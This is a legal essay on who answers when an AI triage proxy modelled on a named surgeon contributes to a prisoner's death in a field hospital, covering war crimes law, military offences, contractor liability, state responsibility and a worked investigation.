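Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of committing a war crime, ordering it or helping others to commit it. A medic who deliberately leaves a treatable prisoner to die has committed a crime even if a proxy recommended doing so. A colonel who orders medics to follow the proxy, knowing that it recommends leaving such prisoners to die, may be guilty of ordering the crime. If the proxy acts without a medic, the colonel has nobody to order, and prosecutors would have to show that the colonel personally committed the crime by using the proxy.

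Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for liability. Article 30 of the Statute normally requires the accused to have meant to cause a result or known it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Heller (2023), an international lawyer who also advises the ICC's prosecutor, notes that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law but not for direct liability under the Statute.

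The difference matters for a proxy because a risk that is small in each case can be large over a year. Suppose tests show that each prisoner has a one-in-20 chance of dying because the proxy put them last for no medical reason, and the colonel leaves it running. For any one prisoner, the colonel is reckless but far from certain that the prisoner will die. If 100 prisoners pass through the hospital, the chance that at least one dies this way is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel knew someone would die, though not who. The defence could reply that every army knows some of its missiles will go astray in a long war, and nobody treats that as intent to kill civilians. No court is known to have settled this question for a proxy.

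Proof is harder if nobody has run such tests. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that intent, knowledge and recklessness are difficult to show when a machine behaves unpredictably. Heller answers that an operator who has already seen a system act unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance the next time.

Scharf and Bazzy want to hold more people liable by treating them as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had knowingly contributed to the killings, partly by supplying weapons, but had not carried them out himself. Scharf and Bazzy would apply the same reasoning to anyone who knowingly deploys an AI system with serious known or foreseeable risks. But the rule used against Katanga concerns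 a group of *persons* with a common criminal purpose, and Katanga knew what the group intended. Software isn't a person, and hospital staff trying to save lives have no criminal purpose.

Heller gives a simpler example, in which an autonomous weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers and kills them. The officer who activated it did not know that it confused the uniforms, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But it is unclear whose crime the programmer would have aided, since the officer committed none. The Rome Statute also requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who merely kept quiet may not have had that purpose.

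A medic who trusted bad advice may have a defence of mistake. Scharf and Bazzy would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI. According to Heller, an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, is enough for an acquittal because the person still lacked the required state of mind. Heller's reading fits the Rome Statute better, and under it a medic who believed the proxy too readily will rarely be a war criminal.

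### Dereliction and other military offences

Military law punishes carelessness more readily. An American court-martial can convict someone of involuntary manslaughter if their culpable negligence caused a death, or of negligent homicide if ordinary carelessness did. Dereliction of duty doesn't require proof that the neglect killed anyone. Under the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial, the maximum confinement for negligent dereliction is three months, or 18 months if it results in death or serious injury. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently.

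The collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors, shows how such a case might go. The crew had accidentally transferred steering between consoles on a touchscreen system they did not understand well, and thought they had lost control of the ship. The Navy first announced a negligent homicide charge against the captain, but he pleaded guilty to dereliction and received a reprimand and a fine. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the controls also pleaded guilty to dereliction. Both had duties towards the people using the system, although neither had designed it.

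Prosecutors would need to identify a similar duty for a proxy. If no regulation, order or custom requires a commander to test it, a charge of failing to do so is weak. An army can easily fix this by ordering named people to run the weekly tests, read the results and control edits to the profile. An officer who certified tests that never took place could then face a charge of making a false official statement. But the army decides whether to prosecute its own members, and the family receives no money from a conviction.

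### Developers and contractors

Scharf and Bazzy's accessory theory would cover developers and procurement officers without requiring proof that they controlled the system on the night. Scharf and Bazzy argue that it would also remove the incentive to remain ignorant of how a system works. That is doubtful if liability requires a *knowing* contribution, because an engineer who avoided finding out would be safer than one who looked. Extending liability to risks the engineer should have foreseen would solve this problem but bring the theory close to punishing negligence. Scharf and Bazzy also acknowledge that large teams build these systems and each member may understand only part of the design.

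A lawsuit for damages is more realistic. It matters most to American soldiers, who generally can't sue their own government but can sue the company that supplied the proxy. The company's main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned when his helicopter crashed off Virginia, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

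A contractor could apply each part of this test to a proxy. The specification was probably precise if the Army approved each number in the colonel's profile, but an instruction to "make it decide like the colonel" would be too vague. A proxy that had drifted might no longer conform to the specification, and a contractor that hid a report showing serious drift would have failed to warn the Army.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited the protection. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, in 2016. The Court's statement of the question, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2025), records the Army's finding that Fluor had violated instructions to supervise the bomber. A lower court had dismissed Hencely's claim against Fluor because it arose from wartime operations under military command. The justices revived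 it by six votes to three. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) holds that the federal interest in combat decisions blocks a claim only where the contractor's conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own.

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* explains that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that the contractor departed from what the government wanted. Replacing a proxy's underlying model without the permission that the contract required would qualify, but faithfully copying an unwise colonel, as the Army had asked, would not. The dissenting justices feared that these lawsuits would still expose military decisions to scrutiny, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military. That seems likely with a proxy, since the company would first ask who approved the profile. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence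 Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could overrule the Court's decision or narrow contractors' protection further.

D6.1, the chatbot persona of Colonel Neal, fits neither case well. The company behind ChatGPT had no Army specification for the persona, so *Boyle* would offer it little protection. But a plaintiff would have to show that a general-purpose chatbot was defective, even though a major had chosen to make it imitate a colonel.

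### The state

A state can be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes that party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains much the same rule. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, under the general law of state responsibility as the UN's International Law Commission set it out in 2001.

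Article 91 refers to acts by "persons". A proxy is not a person, but this is unlikely to help the state much, because persons installed the proxy and let it decide. Kuwali takes the same view of autonomous weapons in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, and adds that a state may be responsible for failing to review or supervise them properly. If a hospital's proxy puts enemy prisoners last because they are enemies, the state has probably violated the Conventions, whether or not any individual intended it.

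However, the remedy mostly belongs to other states. The prisoner's government can demand reparation, but the prisoner usually can't sue under international law. A soldier of the hospital's own army gains nothing, because no foreign government has a claim to bring. Reparation can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over Uganda's conduct in the Congo war, and the International Court of Justice set the compensation at 325 million dollars in 2022.

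### The accountability gap

Suppose an American field hospital abroad uses a proxy that has passed its tests and contains no unlawful preference. The contractor built it to a precise specification that the Army approved. An unusual combination of wounds leads the proxy to put a treatable American soldier last in line for treatment, and the soldier dies before anyone notices. Nobody neglected a duty or had the state of mind required for a crime. The family can't sue the government for care in the field, *Boyle* probably protects the contractor, and no other state has a claim. The family receives death benefits, but there is an accountability gap because nobody answers for the decision.

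The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in 2004. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and user may be unable to do either, so blaming them seems unfair. This description fits a proxy that the staff keep retuning better than one that engineers have frozen, though even a frozen proxy can behave unexpectedly.

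Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a programmer for choices the system makes independently, or a commander for actions beyond the commander's control, and meaningless to punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch made a similar legal argument that commanders would escape liability in most cases. In its 2015 report, the group saw no plausible way to close the gap and called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute.

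Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary army in which someone always answers for violations. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does the soldier's commander. If an exhausted surgeon, rather than a machine, misjudged a patient's wounds, the patient's family would be in much the same position. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but court-martialled none. Heller thinks the lack of accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if they would commit violations that nobody answers for more often than human soldiers do.

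The comparison between humans and proxies depends on whether one counts the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody answers or the number. If human medics wrongly left 40 patients to die in a year and courts convicted someone for ten of the deaths, nobody would answer for the other 30, or 75 per cent. If proxies doing the same work wrongly left 15 to die and there were no convictions, nobody would answer for 100 per cent of the deaths, but the number would be 15. Heller's test would favour the proxies. Sparrow could still object to all 15 deaths, because for Sparrow responsibility is a condition of fighting justly and not only a way to prevent deaths.

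Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that courts rarely punish unlawful attacks but denies that this is inevitable. Criminal law mostly targets intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and armies may use the word "mistake" to hide systemic failures. Bo also thinks comparing humans with machines is misleading, because armies mainly use them together. The software's design may predictably lead a person into error, and human choices about data may cause the software's errors. Aviation accident investigations have often blamed the pilot although automation had taken over much of the flying. Bo fears that courts will similarly blame the operator nearest to an AI system, and notes that no court had yet tried a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

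Replying in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller agrees that teams of humans and machines need study but treats the question as empirical. Trusting a machine too much causes harm only when the machine is wrong, and ignoring it also causes harm when it is right.

That reply works better for targeting than for triage, because many triage decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes errors hard to count. Researchers could still compare how often proxies and medics make clear medical mistakes or decide on unlawful grounds. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from asking different questions. Heller asks whether the gap justifies a ban, and argues well that it doesn't by itself. Bo asks whether the law should leave the gap as it is. The lack of trials after Kunduz is a poor reason to expect none after a proxy's mistakes.

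### What it would cost to close the gap

Strict liability would hold people responsible without proof of fault. In criminal law, this would mean imprisoning a colonel who had tested the proxy properly and could not have foreseen the death. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict criminal liability for that reason. They also reject an attempt to base it on the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule that members of a criminal group can be held responsible for foreseeable crimes by other members. That rule still required foreseeability, and the Cambodian tribunal refused to apply it. Strict civil liability is easier to defend because the penalty is money rather than prison. If contractors were strictly liable, they would charge armies more or stop selling proxies, a concern that also influenced the Supreme Court in *Boyle*.

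In *War Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states answer for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war, even if no individual acted wilfully. She compares autonomous weapons with the industrial machines that led courts to develop modern accident law. She would keep criminal liability for people who deliberately program a weapon to commit such violations. Under her proposal, a prisoner's family could be compensated without having to identify a culprit. But states would have to agree to pay and to create somewhere to bring claims, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. The proposal would also not help the American soldier in the field hospital unless it covered a state's own troops and medical mistakes that break no law of war.

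Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, would move some criminal liability to the people who review and approve a system. They think a commander can't realistically meet a "should have known" standard for AI, and that the officials who approved the system should be liable instead if violations were foreseeable at the time. This gives reviewers a strong reason to test properly, or to approve nothing. The proposal fits a personal proxy imperfectly, because officials may approve the software years before a hospital loads a particular colonel's profile. Each new profile would need its own reviewer. D6.1 would have escaped review altogether, since a major made it without any weapons or medical procurement.

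Another proposal, which *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* calls imputed accountability, is to decide in advance who will answer when every other method of holding someone accountable fails. For a proxy, the deploying commander is a better choice than the modelled officer, because the commander can refuse to switch it on. Whoever is chosen may have to answer for a death that reasonable care would not have prevented, so losing a command is a more proportionate consequence than prison.

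Prohibiting the systems would remove the responsibility gap, but also whatever good they do. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a triage proxy, so an army would need a separate rule that a proxy may only recommend. Casualties would suffer under that rule when no clinician was free to decide. The rule could also fail without anyone noticing if tired medics accepted every recommendation, because their approval would then only provide someone to blame.

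### Blaming the person who was copied

A personal copy adds to the usual debate a named human whose judgment the machine supposedly followed. That officer is easy to blame but may have had no control at all. The copy also gives everyone involved an excuse. The medic can say "that was the colonel's judgment", the colonel can say they never saw the casualty, and the engineers can say they only reproduced the colonel's answers. Each statement may be true even if the person making it did their own job badly.

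Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) tested how people divide responsibility between humans and AI in *Capable but Amoral?* They had about 470 people play drone operators in a simulation, either rescuing survivors or stopping attacks. Each participant worked with a human expert in one mission and an AI expert in the other. Some participants received advice from the expert, while others had 30 seconds to veto the expert's decision. The researchers told all participants that they were ultimately responsible.

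On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.39, the AI's at 2.64, its programmer's at 3.69 and its seller's at 3.81. They held themselves about equally responsible whether they worked with the human or the AI. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to these ratings, except a small one for the programmer. This suggests that replacing a human adviser with software shifts some responsibility to its makers but doesn't make users feel less responsible.

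The experts never gave clearly bad advice, so the ratings are weak evidence about blame after an obvious mistake. A 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Edmond Awad and colleagues examined mistakes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both erred, people blamed the machine less than the human. Neither experiment used a copy of a named person. Researchers could describe the same death to several groups, changing only whether the AI was generic or copied a colonel, and whether the colonel could have stopped it. If people blamed a copied colonel who could not have stopped the death more than a stranger with the same role, officers would have good reason to fear being copied.

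A proxy may instead make responsibility easier to trace, because it has a written profile and an edit log. A surgeon's priorities are mostly in the surgeon's head, and after a death the surgeon may misremember them or lie. Heller similarly finds it hard to imagine that someone could intentionally commit a crime with an autonomous weapon and leave no trace in its system. If a logistics officer lowered the priority of prisoners at 02:10, investigators could use the log to clear the colonel within minutes.

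Logs help only if someone has kept them and the army will release them. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked if it has changed since the death. Records also show what people did more clearly than what they understood. For example, a log might show that the colonel opened a drift report at 23:40 and closed it nine seconds later. That would prove that the colonel had the report, but not that they read the line about prisoners.

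## Investigating a death: one case worked through

The following case is invented. In January, engineers at an American field hospital abroad measure a surgeon's priorities and build a triage proxy from them. The surgeon, a colonel, tries the proxy and certifies it as a fair copy. Before leaving for another post in June, the surgeon agrees in writing that the hospital may use the proxy until December. A new hospital commander arrives that same month. In July, the general who oversees the hospital orders the commander to test the proxy before relying on it and again after any change. The tests must use sets of cases that differ only in one factor that triage must not consider. The commander never arranges them.

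On 3 August, a staff officer edits the profile without the approval that hospital orders require. On 1 September, the contractor replaces the underlying language model without telling anyone. On 12 September, 40 casualties arrive at the hospital, which has three operating places. On the commander's instructions, staff follow the proxy's ranking without reviewing each decision, although the clinician on duty may override it. At 14:10, the proxy ranks a wounded enemy prisoner ninth. Operations take about 90 minutes, so the first three start at once, the next three start at 15:40, and the prisoner's is due to start at 17:10. The prisoner dies at 16:30. An autopsy finds internal bleeding and shows that nobody else had needed surgery more urgently.

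The ranking could have come from the surgeon's January profile, the August edit, the September update or a lawful medical reason. The investigator has to find out which before deciding who should answer for it.

### Opening the inquiry

The United States has to investigate this death. Article 121 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* requires an immediate official enquiry into any prisoner's death that another person caused or may have caused, or whose cause is unknown. People installed the proxy and told the staff to follow it, so the article applies even if a government objects that the proxy isn't a "person". Officials must take statements from witnesses, especially other prisoners, and send them with a report to the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after the interests of the prisoner's country. The other prisoners may know things missing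 from the logs, for instance that the dying prisoner called for help at 15:00 and medics walked past.

The Army would probably use an administrative investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, which establishes facts and can lead to discipline but isn't a criminal trial. *The Army's 'New' Investigative Standards Are Not New at All* (Bracknell, 2025) dates the latest revision to 22 June 2025. According to *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (Global Military Justice Reform, 2025), the controversy over the revision was about three paragraphs that tighten the conditions for opening an investigation and warn against false complaints. The previous edition, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (U.S. Army, 2016), sets out the steps in detail, and an investigator should check each one against the revised text.

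Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases* explains that the revision added a "credibility assessment" before any fact-finding begins. The U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2025-07 Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes* (2025) defines credible evidence as information that would lead a reasonable official to inquire further, and the official must be able to authenticate it. A dead prisoner and a log showing ninth place should easily pass. An anonymous note in August saying that the computer puts prisoners last might have failed, because an Army official told Task & Purpose that a vague anonymous complaint is "probably not actionable". The note could still count against the commander later, because it was a reason to check the proxy. The Army can't use the assessment to avoid an enquiry that the Convention requires.

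Under the 2016 edition, a general in command or an officer who can convene a general court-martial normally appoints the investigation of a death. For combat-related deaths of people outside the Defense Department, which arguably include this one, someone one level higher must appoint it. A likely witness may not appoint the investigation, and someone whose own policies or decisions are under examination should not. That rules out the hospital commander, and probably also the general who issued the July order, because investigators will ask whether anyone enforced it.

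The investigating officer must normally be senior to everyone whose conduct is in question. The surgeon is a colonel and the commander may be one too, so the investigator would have to be a more senior colonel or a general, who may know very little about language models. The investigator can have technically trained assistants and must have a legal adviser.

Commanders can order soldiers and federal employees to testify, but the contractor's engineers can refuse. The investigator must tell soldiers suspected of an offence their rights under Article 31 before questioning them, and can't hold their silence against them. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels must get the chance to be interviewed before an adverse finding, and at least ten business days to respond to the finding. A sergeant who was on duty that afternoon has a right to respond to an adverse finding only if the Army proposes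 to act on it.

The surgeon could also come under investigation. The Army's 2025 directive defines a "subject" broadly enough to include someone whose involvement in an incident may damage their professional standing, and the surgeon's certificate might be enough to meet that definition.

The investigator's findings need only be more likely true than not. A finding that the August edit probably caused the ranking could end someone's career but would fall well short of the proof needed for a conviction. If the evidence points to an edit meant to harm prisoners, criminal investigators should take over that part of the case.

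### Securing and replaying the decision

Investigators should copy the proxy before anyone repairs it. They need the model that ran on 12 September, the profile, the instructions and settings, any stored cases, the edit history, and the logs of who saw or changed the ranking. They also need the January model and profile for comparison. They should record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file is altered, so they can authenticate the copies later. Meanwhile, the staff go back to doing triage themselves.

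Investigators have to replay the case with the casualty reports exactly as the proxy received them at 14:10. Nurses correct charts during the afternoon, and someone may have added the prisoner's falling blood pressure at 15:00. A replay with the corrected chart would test a different decision from the one the proxy faced.

Suppose the contractor still has both models and agrees to hand over copies. Investigators first run the unchanged case 200 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The prisoner gets one of the three operating places in 14 runs, or 7 per cent, so the low ranking was typical of this version. If the prisoner had got a place in 195 runs, investigators would have to consider whether the original ranking was a rare fluke, the log was incomplete or they had tested the wrong version.

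The investigators then change only the prisoner's affiliation and any details in the report that reveal it. When the casualty is a friendly soldier with the same wounds and readings, he gets a place in 188 of 200 runs (94 per cent). As a control, the investigators also change an irrelevant detail, such as the stretcher number. If that changed the casualty's chance of getting a place just as much, the proxy would be unstable rather than biased.

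In this example the control makes no difference, so the prisoner almost certainly lost a place because of affiliation. But the 200 runs all concern one casualty, so they can't show how the proxy treated other prisoners. To find that out, investigators have to replay earlier cases, which would also help to show whether anyone at the hospital should have noticed a pattern.

To find the source of the bias, the investigators change the affiliation again with each combination of model and profile. The table shows whether the change affects who gets a place.

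| Source of the bias | January model, January profile | January model, September profile | September model, January profile | September model, September profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| August edit | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| September update | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No bias | No | No | No | No |

In a fifth possible pattern, only the last combination is biased. The edit and the update would then have caused the problem together, although each was harmless alone. Bias in all four combinations doesn't prove that the surgeon was biased, since the January model might have been biased from the start. Investigators should run that model with no profile and read the surgeon's original answers.

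They should also ask what would have happened to the casualty ranked third. If the prisoner had gone first, the third casualty would have waited until 15:40 and might have died instead. This affects how much harm the ranking did, but it doesn't make an unlawful ranking lawful.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which attaches to a human being. The replay provides traceability. It can show that the August edit moved the prisoner from second to ninth, but not whether the staff officer intended that.

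### What people could have known at 14:10

The investigators now know the autopsy result and the outcome of the replays, which nobody knew on the afternoon of the death. A rule from one of the Nuremberg trials limits how they can use that knowledge.

In late 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's army retreated from Finland into northern Norway and destroyed houses, bridges and ports across the province of Finnmark to hinder a Soviet pursuit that never came in the expected strength. In 1948, an American military tribunal acquitted him on the charge arising from this destruction. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces its reasoning. The judges thought the destruction might well have been unnecessary in retrospect, but held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and that an honest conclusion could be wrong without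 being criminal.

Rendulic may not have deserved the benefit of this rule. In the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), Nobuo Hayashi describes research by historians who doubt that Rendulic himself thought such complete destruction was necessary. Hitler had ordered it at the urging of the Nazi governor of Norway, who had political reasons, and the prosecutors left inconsistencies in the testimony unchallenged. The rule has become well established all the same. According to Hayashi, it now protects only mistakes that are reasonable as well as honest, and a mistake that results from failing to check the available information isn't reasonable. (Heller would acquit even for a careless mistake, but an administrative inquiry can criticise carelessness either way.)

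American policy puts more weight on the commander's honesty. The Department of Defense announced in 2023 that its revised Law of War Manual lets commanders act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that the relevant paragraph still doesn't say *reasonably* available. Both passages concern attacks, so they apply to triage only by analogy.

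At the hospital, the rule means investigators can't blame anyone for missing a haemorrhage that the 14:10 readings didn't reveal. If the readings showed a racing pulse and very low blood pressure, the information was available, but perhaps only the proxy had processed it. Hayashi leaves open what "available" should mean when the decision-maker may not be human. A commander who told the staff not to review the proxy's decisions should get little benefit from nobody having looked.

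In the replays, a friendly soldier got a place 94 per cent of the time and the prisoner 7 per cent, but the commander didn't know this on 12 September. The commander did have orders to run tests designed to expose such a gap. If the tests would have exposed it, the commander can't easily call the mistake reasonable.

The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic was much stricter about reports received at a commander's own headquarters. It would not ordinarily let a commander deny knowledge of them, and it treated failure to read them as a dereliction of duty. If a report that prisoners were waiting longer had reached the commander's office on 5 September, not having opened it would be a weak defence.

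The tribunal also said that absent commanders normally answer for what follows from a policy they set, but not for an emergency that called for a fresh decision by someone else, unless they approved of that decision afterwards. If the commander was at a meeting 30 kilometres away at 14:10, being away would be no excuse, because letting the proxy rank casualties without review was the commander's policy. A prosecutor might call the January profile a policy that the surgeon left behind, but the tribunal was discussing commanders who were temporarily away and still in charge, and the surgeon had given up the post in June.

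Investigators should therefore record separately what each person knew. The surgeon knew the January answers and whatever the February trial showed, but nothing about the edit or the update. The commander knew about the July order and the missing tests. The staff officer knew about the edit, though perhaps not its effect. The contractor knew about the update and may have tested it. The clinician on duty knew what was visible on the ward.

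### Asking the surgeon

Asking the surgeon "Would you have done this?" produces weak evidence, partly because the surgeon will probably learn that the prisoner died. It is hard to recreate a choice among 40 living casualties once you know which one was about to bleed to death. The surgeon also has a reputation to protect, and possibly a career. Even an honest answer describes the surgeon's judgment in the autumn, after months in another post, not in January, when engineers measured it. In the kidney studies, people reversed some hard choices within two weeks.

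Suppose investigators begin by thinking it equally likely that the surgeon's priorities in January were biased against prisoners or unbiased. They expect an unbiased surgeon to answer "no, I would have put the prisoner first" 95 per cent of the time. A biased surgeon might well say the same 80 per cent of the time, out of hindsight or self-interest. After hearing "no", the probability that the surgeon was unbiased is:

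0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

The answer has barely moved the probability of bias from 50 per cent. A "yes" would be more informative, because it goes against the surgeon's interests. It would raise the probability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two answers doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

The January answers are better evidence of the surgeon's views because the surgeon gave them before anyone had died. But they are about imaginary patients, and a dozen probes may have missed the relevant tendency.

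Investigators might want to give the surgeon the 40 reports without saying where they came from. If they suspect the surgeon of an offence, Article 31 requires them to give a warning first, which would reveal much of what they wanted to hide. They could instead ask several independent surgeons to rank the casualties from the 14:10 reports, with affiliation and outcome hidden. That would show whether ninth place was medically defensible, which is more useful to know than whether the original surgeon would have chosen it.

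Knowing for certain how the surgeon would have ranked the prisoner wouldn't settle who is responsible. If the surgeon would also have put the prisoner ninth because of affiliation, that wouldn't excuse the commander or make the surgeon guilty, since the surgeon had no control over the proxy by September. If the surgeon would have put the prisoner first, the proxy was a bad copy, but a bad copy can still produce a lawful ranking. Comparing the proxy with the surgeon mainly helps investigators trace where the bias came from and judge whether the surgeon took care over the certificate.

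### How the cause changes the result

The table gives the likely result for each person if investigators confirm one of five causes. It assumes that the commander had received no warning of bias. In the fourth case, the 14:10 readings looked stable and the bleeding showed only later. In the fifth, the proxy ranked the prisoner first and warned of internal bleeding, but the clinician on duty moved the prisoner to ninth.

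In all five cases, the commander could face a charge of dereliction for ignoring the July order, even if the tests would have made no difference, so the table covers only responsibility for the death. "Settled" means that existing rules give a clear answer once investigators have proved the facts, although no court is known to have applied them to a proxy. "Arguable" means that lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "uncovered" means that no existing rule clearly makes the person responsible.

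| Cause | Modelled surgeon | Deploying commander | Hospital staff | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy of the surgeon's bias | Nothing for being copied; possible discipline over the certificate (arguable) | Dereliction resulting in death (arguable) | Nothing, unless someone saw the prisoner getting worse and did nothing (arguable) | Probably protected if the Army approved the profile (arguable) |
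| Model update | Nothing (settled) | No clear liability, because the July test would have found nothing (uncovered) | As above (arguable) | Possible damages for an unapproved update (arguable) |
| Staff edit | Nothing (settled) | Dereliction resulting in death, if the commander should have known of the edit (arguable) | Discipline for the officer who made the edit (settled) | Nothing, unless poor access controls let the edit through (arguable) |
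| Lawful ranking, bad outcome | Nothing (settled) | Nothing for the ranking itself, but letting a proxy decide alone is untested (arguable) | Nothing, if they kept re-examining those waiting (settled) | Nothing (settled) |
| Correct warning, overruled | Nothing (settled) | Nothing, unless the commander had reason to expect unlawful triage (settled) | The clinician answers if the reason was not medical (settled) | Nothing (settled) |

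In the first and third cases, a charge of dereliction resulting in death is no more than arguable, because prosecutors would have to prove that the tests would have exposed the bias in time and that the prisoner would otherwise have lived. A war crimes charge is even less likely, since the commander had no warning and courts haven't accepted a proxy as a subordinate. The staff officer who edited the profile would be in much more serious trouble if messages showed that the edit was meant to let prisoners die.

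The model update leaves the widest accountability gap. In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, Chris Jenks accepts that nobody would be criminally liable for a first failure that was not reasonably foreseeable. If the contract allowed unannounced updates, the contractor may escape liability too. Filler argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Here that would be the Army's choice to buy a service that could change overnight. That is a fair criticism of whoever agreed to the contract, but it isn't grounds for a criminal charge.

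In the fifth case the proxy was right. The law is clearest here because a human made the decision. Investigators have to find out why the clinician disagreed with the proxy, and a note made at the time, such as "pulse settled, abdomen soft", would be better evidence than an explanation given a week later.

Whoever answers individually, the United States would probably still be responsible for a ranking based on affiliation.

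### The record that would change most answers

Losing the exact version that ran on 12 September, together with its 14:10 inputs, would damage the investigation most. Without them, the investigator couldn't reliably tell the first four causes apart. The edit history would show that someone changed the profile, and the contractor might admit to the update, but neither would show what the change did to this prisoner. The surgeon, the staff officer and the contractor could each blame one of the others, and the investigator might have to find that the evidence doesn't establish a cause.

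The record of what reached the commander matters most for the commander's own liability. If the mail server shows that the report of 5 September arrived, the commander had notice of possible unlawful triage a week before the death. Command responsibility then becomes a serious argument in the first three cases, though prosecutors would still have to identify a subordinate who committed a crime. Replaying the software cannot recreate this record, because a replay doesn't show who had read about the software's behavior.

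The hospital should keep its own copy of every version it uses, because an administrative investigator can't force the contractor to produce one. The 2016 regulation requires the Army to keep reports with adverse information about officers ranked major to colonel for at least ten years, and other reports for at least five. Under the same regulation, a deployed unit should give its replacement a copy of any investigation into its operations before going home. If the replacement unit is also taking over the proxy, it should get that report before using the proxy to rank casualties.
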